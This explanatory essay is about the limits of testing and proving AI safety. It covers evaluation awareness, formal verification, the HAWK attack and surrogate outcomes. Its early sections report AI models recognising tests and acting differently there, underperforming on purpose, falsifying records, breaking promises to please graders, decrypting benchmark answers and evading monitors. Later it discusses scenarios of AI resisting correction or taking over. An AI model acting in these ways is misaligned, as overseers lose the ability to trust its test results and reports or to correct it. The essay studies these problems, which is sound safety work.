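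In any test of a possibly dangerous AI, testers have to make sure that it can't do serious harm, so they give it fake money, a fake network or fake weapons. However realistic they make the rest, the test still differs from the situation they most want to know about, in which the AI could do serious harm. They may be able to hide the difference from a particular model, since no model notices everything. But to know that they had succeeded, they would need to know how well the model recognises tests and what it does when it recognises one.

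### Models that recognise a test

Models are already fairly good at telling tests from real conversations. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Apollo Research and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found leading models surprisingly good at this. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

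How often a model mentions that it might be in a test doesn't show how well it can recognise one. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research and found no cases of it. When the models reasoned before acting, Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned in 17% of cases that it might be in a test, about half as often as Sonnet 4.5. But when the institute asked them, the models could reliably tell its alignment tests from ordinary use.

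AI models now mention more often that they might be in a test. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recalls that an early model did so in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, and that Apollo later saw much stronger signs in OpenAI's o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI compared saved versions of o3 from a period of reinforcement learning before any safety training. The share of replies in which the model recognized an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training had included no alignment tests. In tests of ability, the share of replies in which it thought it was in an alignment test stayed at zero, so the model wasn't simply calling everything an alignment test.

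A broader habit grew in both kinds of test. OpenAI calls it *metagaming*, which means reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the work. Its effect on behaviour varied. In a test of whether o3 falsifies records under pressure, the share of replies with such reasoning fell from 54.9% late in this training to 2.7% in the released model, and the share with bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where the model found out that a high score would stop its own release, the reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

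OpenAI can't yet tell whether the apparent success of safety training on falsified records came from o3 learning to behave well for good reasons or learning not to write down its reasoning about graders. It was often unclear whether o3 even thought it was in a test, because it used "evaluation" and "training" more or less interchangeably.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models studied at OpenAI behaved worse in safety tests than in similar situations in production. People usually worry about the opposite, that models behave better in tests than in real use. In the situations compared, an agent working on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misidentified what the test was for. An agent might mistake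 a test of caution for a test of persistence and ignore a warning that it would have heeded in production.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that the task was an evaluation did not significantly change their scores. Stating a purpose for the evaluation changed the scores substantially, and correct and incorrect purposes moved them in opposite directions. peralice's result with Fable 5.2 does not necessarily conflict with this, because the line that reduced the model's cheating described the benchmark as a measure of "agent behaviour" and so revealed part of its purpose.

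A model's purpose matters because the model may have learned to do whatever earns a good grade. In an earlier experiment, a program earned a reward for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. It learned to run to the right, which looked the same as seeking the coin until somebody moved the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained one copy of a saved version of the model on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped.

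Both copies then took a coding test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. For a version from early in training, the two copies behaved much alike. But a late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty, according to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

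Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of a smaller model, one trained to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right one each time. It therefore seems to measure whom a model follows, but it doesn't show why. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid changes that would interfere with some other aim, and Højmark's team count both as reward-seeking. The o3 versions they studied also had no safety training, so 87% is not an estimate for any product that people use.

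To interpret a test score, it is useful to know what cheema calls *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests and recognises 40% of them as tests. It could be misbehaving in 0.2% of the tests it recognises and 3.2% of the others, or in 4.25% of those it recognises and 0.5% of the others. The rate in real use is probably nearer 3.2% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. We can't tell from the 43% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.2 which case applies. The two groups of tests may also differ in other ways, so the best evidence comes from experiments like Hsu and Arnesen's, which change only what the model learns about the test.

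Some models also exploit the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a published benchmark and decrypted its answers. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same setup. METR's estimate of the length of tasks the model can complete depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and handled the affected runs.

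A low cheating rate can mislead too. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Most of that benchmark consists of traps built by researchers. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming test that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice tentatively thinks it lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, the benchmark mainly measured how well Fable 5.2 recognises traps.

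### One decisive try, or many small ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares, who draw the most pessimistic conclusion, divide the development of AI into Before, when no AI can kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when one can. In their view, developers have to test their designs Before, but the designs have to work After, because a failure then would leave nobody to try again.

They consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could trick a weak AI into believing it had a chance to take over and train it not to, but this would work only on an AI weak enough to fall for the trick. Researchers could also read an AI's internal states and predict what it would do with real power, but the prediction would depend on an untested theory of how those states change as the AI grows more capable. Some people suggest having several superintelligent AIs police each other, but that scheme would also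 get its first real test only after the AIs were able to take over.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to Newton's physics, which made correct predictions in many fields but fails near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the only hints of this failure were oddities such as a drift in Mercury's orbit, which differed from the prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century. A regulator who forbade a journey to another star because of that drift would have seemed ridiculous, even though the decision would have been right. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed the first time when they have a strong enough theory, as with some space probes, but they object that AI researchers have nothing close to such a theory.

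Karnofsky describes milder versions of the worry. His "King Lear problem" is named after Shakespeare's king, who gives his realm to the two daughters who flatter him and then discovers their contempt. An AI might likewise behave well for as long as people can shut it down, and its behaviour during that time would not show what it would do afterwards. His "lab mice problem" is that researchers may have to study AIs too simple to show the behaviour that matters, such as deliberate deception, much as medical researchers study mice. Karnofsky concludes that it could be hard to know whether AI is safe, which is a weaker claim than that the first attempt will fail. The lab mice problem is also smaller now than when he wrote, because models now deceive people in tests and researchers can study how.

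Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has long been more optimistic. He expects abilities to grow in steps, without a sudden jump to superintelligence. If AI systems tend to deceive people, he expects some to do it clumsily at first, as children do, and get caught. Developers would then know they had a serious problem, and Shah thinks they would solve it. Critics reply that AI developers tend to try random fixes until something seems to work, and that a single careless developer could be enough to cause a disaster. Shah answers that developers tolerate flaws such as bias because the systems seem worth having anyway. He doesn't think they would be as relaxed about compelling evidence that a system would kill them.

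Steady progress alone doesn't settle the question in Shah's favour. A clerk's savings might grow by the same amount every month, but in one particular month she can first afford to quit, and years of politeness to her boss are poor evidence of what she will say then. For Yudkowsky and Soares to be right, AI must have a similar threshold, and the first failure beyond it must be irreversible. For Shah to be right, the dangerous tendencies must appear below the threshold, in systems that people can still correct. The corrections must also remove the cause and not just the visible behaviour, and every developer who gets that far must make them.

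Events in 2025 and 2026 give Shah's view some support. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Apollo noticed evaluation awareness when it appeared in 1% or 2% of cases, and began to track it. After a series of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model built to work on long tasks. It turned the failures into tests, and found that improving the model's results on those tests also made the model safer in production.

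But developers haven't always solved the problems they noticed. Hobbhahn says that some of o3's alignment training at least doubled its evaluation awareness. Over a year later, OpenAI reported still more of it in GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to fix the model's growing ability to evade monitors. He expects that reading its reasoning will soon be of little use where it matters most, though for now it can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that in September 2026 OpenAI itself doubted that the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

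None of these systems held real power, so the evidence is much more relevant to the steps than to the threshold. Both sides would expect developers to find and fix faults in weaker models, so another such fix should hardly change anyone's mind. It would be more informative if researchers could use one generation of models to predict how the next would behave in situations the earlier one had never faced. So far they have had mixed success. Using replayed conversations, OpenAI forecast most of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour quite well but badly underestimated its "calculator hacking". That error did little damage because OpenAI could measure the real rate after release and correct the method. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will get such a second try at the threshold.

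### Consequences nobody can trace

Even if an AI design never changed and its users never adapted to it, it would have consequences that no test could reveal. Everything people do has such consequences. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any act can change who meets whom and when, and so which children are born, affecting every later generation. Lenman argues that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, and that this is a serious problem for *consequentialism*, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

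A chatbot with a billion users will change who is born, if only because some couples stay up later using it and conceive at a different time. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why this need not trouble anyone who is choosing between two acts. Suppose a future tyrant would kill 100 million people. Design A might lead to his birth, but so might design B, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely to do so than the other. If both have the same probability p, the expected loss is p × 100 million lives for each design. These losses cancel when an evaluator compares the designs, which leaves only the differences she has some reason to expect.

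Greaves thinks a harder kind of cluelessness remains, which she calls *complex*. It arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A companion chatbot might lower the birth rate by keeping people at home, or raise it by relieving depression and making them more ready to meet someone. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad. An evaluator might only be able to narrow the total effect to between −50 and +50 units, compared with a foreseeable benefit of 3. Greaves considers whether a reasonable person in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. On that view, the evaluator may be unable to say that releasing the chatbot is better than not releasing it.

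An evaluator can't say that the chatbot is worse than the alternatives, either, because keeping it off the market, delaying it for a year and releasing a rival's design all have distant consequences that are just as hard to trace. "We can't know where this will lead" is true of every option, so it doesn't count against any particular one. To prefer one design to another, she needs a reason to expect the other's effects to be worse. The worry that a companion app will make teenagers lose friends is such a reason, but the worry that it will change who marries whom is not.

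## Where is conclusive validation possible?

Some questions about computer systems can be answered conclusively, even though nobody can trace all of a chatbot's distant consequences. Suppose a program sorts a list of names alphabetically. Its output is correct if it contains exactly the names that went in and every adjacent pair is in the right order. A few lines of code can check both conditions, and anyone can rerun the check.

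Three conditions make this check conclusive. The specification classes every possible output as right or wrong, a procedure exists that decides which class an output belongs to, and the answer depends only on the two lists. The claim that the same program will make the office run better meets none of these conditions.

Checking one output covers only one list. To know that the program will sort every possible list, somebody has to prove it.

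### Seventeen million lines

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a *formal proof* as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. He found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

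Nobody could have read it in a day. Yet in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), posted the next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They had established four things:

- The statement was the right one. It came from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiled. Dozens of people tried it and got the same file.
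- The code proved that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the two.
- Every step was valid. Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, found no error.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have changed the statement to fit the proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden unproved assumption in any of the 175,187 files.

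The checking programs could still be faulty. Lean has had a *soundness bug*, a fault that could let a false proof through. But two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. To doubt the result now, someone would have to doubt set theory or believe that many computers made matching mistakes.

People can have this certainty without understanding the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Its 22 November version still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright, although computers had already checked everything.

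Such a check can still go wrong in the specification. Fermat's Last Theorem says that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person who knows Lean would notice this quickly, but other statements are much harder to check. One recent proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

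A correct proof can also prove something other than the result a reader expects. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its AI-generated theorems in October 2026, and Buzzard counts about 38 cases where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that the code did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the paper's title could easily have assumed it.

### Software with a proof

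Programs can have proofs too, because a program is a precise text and its behaviour follows from rules. The best-known example is seL4, a *kernel*, the part of an operating system that controls what all the other programs may do. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes its proof. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that this code meets its specification took about 200,000 lines. Testing had found 16 faults in the code, and the work on the proof found another 144.

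Klein's team said the proof assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, makes no mistakes, that about 600 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct, and that the hardware works as described. Later work removed the compiler assumption for some processors by checking the machine instructions directly. The hardware assumption is harder to remove. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two ways of stealing secrets by timing the effects of instructions that a processor runs before checking whether it should. The proof's model of a processor left out such timing, so the proof remained valid but did not protect against these attacks.

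Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then run the model and the real code on the same inputs to see whether they agree. The proof therefore covers only the model, and Amazon relies on ordinary testing to show that the product matches it.

Even with these gaps, a proof offers something that a long test record can't. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compare two beliefs an engineer might hold: that a program rarely fails, and that it has no dangerous faults at all. If P is the probability that it has none, the chance that it gets through T uses without a failure is

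P + (1 − P) × (the chance that a faulty program survives T uses)

The probability that a system runs for a time T without a dangerous failure is at least P, the probability that it has no dangerous faults, however large T is. The paper's example is an airliner type with 400 aircraft, each making 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights in total. If a critical system fails on average once in 10 million flights, the fleet has only a 70% chance of completing those flights without a failure, and the chance keeps falling if the aircraft stay in service. An engineer who is 95% sure that the system has no dangerous faults can be at least 95% sure that it won't fail dangerously in those 30 years, or in the 30 years after that.

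Bertolino and Strigini think conclusive validation is plausible in only a few cases. One is a program that does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold. Another is a claim about one well-defined kind of failure that a formal proof excludes. They also want realistic tests as a safeguard. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket contained a fault that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test could have revealed a problem.

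### Quick answers and cheap trials

Testing can settle a question without proof if the trials are alike, take few resources and give results quickly. Butler and Finelli's flight computer would need about ten billion hours of testing, which is over a million years. Ten billion hours contain about 14 million months, so a system that receives one input a month would need about 14 million test inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, a computer could run them in about 16 days.

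Conclusive validation is possible for a spam filter because the person who receives an email can tell at once whether the filter was right. If it misjudges 1,000 of 100,000 randomly chosen emails, its error rate is between 0.94% and 1.06% with 95% confidence. But this result becomes outdated when spammers change their emails to get past the filter, because the tested emails no longer resemble the new ones.

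The 16-day test also assumes that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. If a person talks to a chatbot once a month for ten years, a computer could simulate all 120 conversations in minutes. But what she says in the hundredth depends on how the first 99 affected her, and the computer would have to invent that effect.

### The case of HAWK

Cryptography seems as if it should allow conclusive validation, like the Riemann proof, because it is mathematics and attackers have a precise goal. HAWK is a *digital signature* scheme, a method for confirming who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included Leiden researchers designed it to withstand future quantum computers. It had reached the third round of a competition held by NIST, the American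 standards institute, after two years of expert review.

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on the cryptographic algorithm HAWK, which one of the company's researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview. Constantin's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (2026) reported that developing the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), the model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had exploited. HAWK's designers withdrew the algorithm the day after the announcement.

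The attack roughly halves HAWK's security in bits. If breaking a scheme takes 2¹²⁸ steps, it has 128 bits of security, and halving that to 64 makes the attack about 18 billion billion times faster. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, Green (2026) points out that nobody had deployed HAWK, and that doubling the key size could in theory repair it, but would reduce the efficiency it was chosen for. Green finds it especially worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only well-known tools that nobody had combined in this way.

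HAWK did not meet the second condition, that a procedure exists to decide whether the specification is met. "No fast attack exists" is a claim about every possible algorithm, and no known procedure can search them all. Cryptographers can often prove that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve some mathematical problem, but they believe the problem is hard mainly because clever people have failed to solve it. A working attack, by contrast, is easy to confirm. In a few hours, Anthropic's code broke a weakened version of HAWK that the designers had published as a challenge.

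Suppose the experts had started with a 10% probability that HAWK had a serious flaw, and thought reviewers would have a 75% chance of finding such a flaw in two years. After a clean review, they would put the probability of a flaw at about 2.7%. But the 75% is a guess about how hard an unknown flaw is to find. It also applies only to reviewers like the ones who looked, so their two years of work gave little evidence about what a new kind of reviewer would find in 60 hours.

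Much AI safety testing is lopsided in the same way. One conversation in which a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent proves that this can happen. If a hundred experts try for a month to get such an explanation and fail, their failure reflects both the chatbot and their own methods, and the result doesn't show how much is due to each.

### Proving that an AI is safe

Some researchers want to replace such searches with proofs. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to keep control of AI systems more capable than people, since even those systems can't do what is mathematically impossible. Their main idea is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A powerful AI could write a program and a proof that the program obeys some rule, and people could run the proof through a small, trusted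 checker without having to trust the AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more detailed plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It needs a *world model* that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

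Advocates of conclusive validation have a good reason to want more than statistics. A test record describes typical use, but attackers look for unusual inputs that nobody tested. If a system fails on one input in a trillion, ordinary users may never enter that input, but an attacker may search for it and then use it every day.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a reply to this programme, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, but only rough, short-term ones about physical things. For instance, proving that a DNA-making machine will never produce anything dangerous would require a mathematical account of what every DNA sequence does in a human body. It would also require accurate facts about the particular machine, and inspectors would have to keep checking that nobody had tampered with it. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993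 of this gap between a formal description and the real system.

The objection that proofs take too much work for most people has weakened since then. The proof for seL4 took years of expert work, but AI can now write millions of lines of proof. Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in code that Buzzard puts at 13 million lines. But making proofs easier to write doesn't supply a world model or a specification and, if anything, makes those two the bottleneck.

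The value of a safety proof depends heavily on its world model, as CFCs show. A chemist in 1930 with unlimited computing power could have specified that the gas must not burn or poison anyone, and proved from everything then known that it met the specification. The proof would have been valid but, like Midgley's tests, would not have revealed that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

The case for proof is stronger for narrow claims. Engineers can describe the software and the boundary involved in a claim such as "This agent cannot send a file outside the company's network", and a proof of it could be very useful even if it rests on a list of assumptions, as seL4's does. Proving that ten years with a companion app will not leave teenagers with fewer friends would require a mathematical model of adolescence. Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that a model need only be cautious, overstating the harm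 where there is uncertainty, but someone who doesn't know how large an effect could be, or its direction, can't tell which assumptions are cautious.

### What people have proved about neural networks

The systems in question are *neural networks*, which compute their answers from millions or billions of learned numbers called *parameters*. A tiny network shows how a proof about one can work. Suppose it takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs

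max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x)

An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each of the two terms is at most 1, so the output is at most 2, which is too loose a bound. She therefore splits the input range at 0.5, so that two simple calculations cover its infinitely many inputs. In the lower half, the first term is always 0 and the second is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. In the upper half, the first term is at most 1 and the second is at most 0.5, so the output is at most 1.5.

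Larger networks need far more splits. Each unit of this kind is either switched on or at zero, so 300 of them have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification programs avoid most of these by finding bounds that cover many combinations at once. Published results include these:

| Work | Network | What it proved |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, *Reluplex* (2017) | Experimental collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, 300 units each | For most of the networks, an aircraft coming straight at them never gets the answer "no conflict" |
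| Entries in the VNN-COMP verification contest (from 2022) | VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters | For some images, specified tiny changes don't alter the label |
| Carlini and colleagues, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023) | A large image classifier with added noise and a majority vote | For 71% of test images, no change below a set size alters the correct label, with a small chance of error |
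| Gross and colleagues, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance* (2024) | 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots | A minimum accuracy at picking the largest of a few numbers |

The changes to the images are very small. In Carlini's result, the largest permitted change, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, would move each brightness value by about a third of one step on a scale of 255. Size is a further obstacle for chatbots, since GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, over a thousand times as many as VGG-16.

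But the main problem may be specification rather than size. Every property in the table compares a network's output with a simple rule or with another output of the same network. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note that many of the properties people want from machine learning have no formal specification. Engineers often use learning because they can't write down the task. Bensalem and colleagues also observe that failures in learned systems are too easy to find to expect perfection, and recommend aiming for statistical guarantees. A faster verifier would not help an engineer who can't express "makes its users lonelier" in terms of the network's inputs and outputs.

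### Questions with no agreed answer

Some specifications are missing because people disagree about what they want. Suppose a companion chatbot leaves its users more content but with fewer friends. Even a perfect ten-year forecast of both effects would not settle whether the design is harmful, because that depends on how much friendship matters apart from the happiness it brings. Lean could confirm that a conclusion follows from the premise "whatever makes people content is good for them", but not that the premise is true.

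In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about this problem for years, compares AI doing philosophy with AI drawing hands. Early image generators often drew hands with four or six fingers. Good training data was scarce, and hands take up little of most pictures. But anyone can spot a bad hand, so developers got quick feedback, and Dai later added that AI had become much better at drawing them. Philosophy also has little good training data, and it lacks quick feedback because people don't agree on which answers are right. They also have no clear account of how philosophers make progress when they do. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai adds that almost nobody is working on explaining that progress.

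Dai worries about this partly because some mistakes may be permanent. Governments can usually reverse a bad economic policy, but people who gained the power to lock in their present values might do so before finding out what was wrong with those values. AI systems might also become so persuasive that people accept bad arguments whose flaws they can't see.

One commenter on the two posts expected AI systems to learn philosophy from existing books and human feedback, as they learn other subjects, and thought that people wouldn't hand power to systems they could see were bad at it. That works if people can see the failures, which is the point in dispute. Another argued that philosophers, like physicists, need contact with reality and would learn more by building companies and institutions. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had settled that way. The same commenter suggested that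 there may be no right way to do philosophy, a possibility Dai takes seriously. If so, no better test could supply the missing check.

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, giving perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. One argument is that people already know things they can't verify, such as that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution didn't select people for knowing this but produced a general ability to reason, and AI developers could aim at good reasoning more directly. This is a fair reply to the view that knowledge always needs a test. But people agree that the universe is more than five minutes old, while even those who reason well disagree about moral questions.

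Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder" in which human philosophers could grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and the best AIs could then grade the next generation. The idea relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. The risk is that each generation gets better at whatever the previous one rates highly. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might both reach the top of the ladder and still disagree.

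A plan from the researcher Carl Shulman comes closest to a test. Developers would build several AIs that reason in different ways, for example by giving more weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would see which do best on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about ethics. The plan depends on that skill carrying over to ethics. It might, but Bentham's Bulldog points out that ethics may depend on starting from the right intuitions, which a good record in forecasting would not reveal.

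Bentham's Bulldog would trust an answer more if AIs that use different methods agreed on it. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. When teams independently wrote programs for the same task, the programs still tended to fail on the same inputs, and AIs that learned from the same books may share moral blind spots.

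## What can be measured now about effects that come later?

Most questions about long-term effects don't meet the conditions for conclusive validation, so evaluators look for a *surrogate measure*, an early result that stands in for a later one. Cancer researchers use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, and a chatbot company might use loneliness after a month as a surrogate for friendships after ten years. The month-long trial of ChatGPT measured loneliness, but nobody has shown that this predicts friendships ten years later.

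In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what makes a surrogate valid. *Informed decision‐making* explains that he wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to also be a valid test for an effect on the real outcome. For this, the surrogate mainly has to predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

In an imaginary study of a companion app, the surrogate is how many evenings people spend with friends in the third month, and the outcome is having no close friends five years later. If, among people who saw friends once a week in the third month, 10% of the app's users and 10% of non-users end up friendless, and the two groups also match at every other number of evenings, the surrogate captures the app's whole effect. If the figures are 15% and 10%, the app does harm in some way that counting evenings misses. Most treatments do more than one thing, and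 *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's requirement that a surrogate capture the whole effect "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". Checking it also requires waiting five years for the outcome.

### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

People who have had a heart attack often get extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have more of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so they reasonably expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, it enrolled patients with at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first tried the drugs on these patients, then compared drug with placebo only in those whose extra beats the drugs could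 suppress. The drugs had therefore already succeeded by the early measure, fewer extra beats, before the comparison began.

NEJM Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%), compared with 26 among the 743 on placebo (3.5%), after an average of ten months. The researchers stopped testing both drugs early but continued with a third, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that they stopped that test early too, after too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug.

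The extra beats may have been a sign of a badly damaged heart rather than the cause of death. If so, suppressing them would have done neither good nor harm. The drugs must therefore also have affected the heart in some way that didn't show up in the count of extra beats, and the researchers could not say how.

Data on late outcomes can also mislead when people apply them too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later kept flecainide from patients with quite different heart conditions, about whom CAST had no data.

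### Combining several early results

An obvious remedy is to measure more things early, so that fewer of the routes from the treatment to the late outcome go unmeasured. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine these early results. The method needs data from a trial that is too recent to have late results, and older records that contain both the early results and the late outcome. The older records needn't include who got the treatment. Researchers use them to learn how well each early result predicts the late outcome, then predict that outcome for everyone in the trial. Finally, they compare the average prediction for the treated group with the average for the control group.

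Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial finds the companion app reduces users' time with friends by half an evening a month and raises their loneliness by 0.1 points. In the older records, each lost evening is associated with a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of people who are friendless five years later, and each point of loneliness with a rise of 10 percentage points. The index then predicts that the app will leave an extra 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2% of its users friendless after five years.

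Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, a randomised trial had followed 5,445 people for nine years, and the programme had raised their average employment rate over that time by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the late results aside and tried to predict them from the early ones, using records of 13,725 people at three other sites:

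| Quarters of data | Effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's early lead faded, so extrapolating from the first 18 months would have overestimated its effect by more than 80%. With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the actual effect. But someone using it at the time would not have known to wait that long, and after three quarters its estimate was still a third too low. Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of surrogates that have worked before and use them to evaluate similar programmes.

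The method rests on three assumptions. The trial must compare like with like, which randomisation ensures. The early results must capture the whole effect, as Prentice required. They must also predict the outcome equally well in the trial and in the records. Researchers can't test the second assumption with the data they normally have. Athey and colleagues could test it only because they had nine years of results. Without this assumption, six quarters of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise, so nearly all of the precision came from the assumption.

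The third assumption looks at least as doubtful for a new kind of AI design. The older records describe people who had no companion app. Loneliness gave them a reason to call someone, and most of them may have recovered within a year. An equally lonely person with an agreeable chatbot may not call anyone. People with the same score after one month could therefore have quite different lives later, depending on whether they had a chatbot.

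### Two weeks against two years

Online platforms have the most practice at judging long-term effects from short tests, since the large ones each run over 10,000 experiments a year. Most experiments last two weeks or less, but the companies mainly care about what users do months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities had learned about this problem.

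The experts mostly agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months 95% of the time. This is reassuring about ordinary changes, though two months isn't very long.

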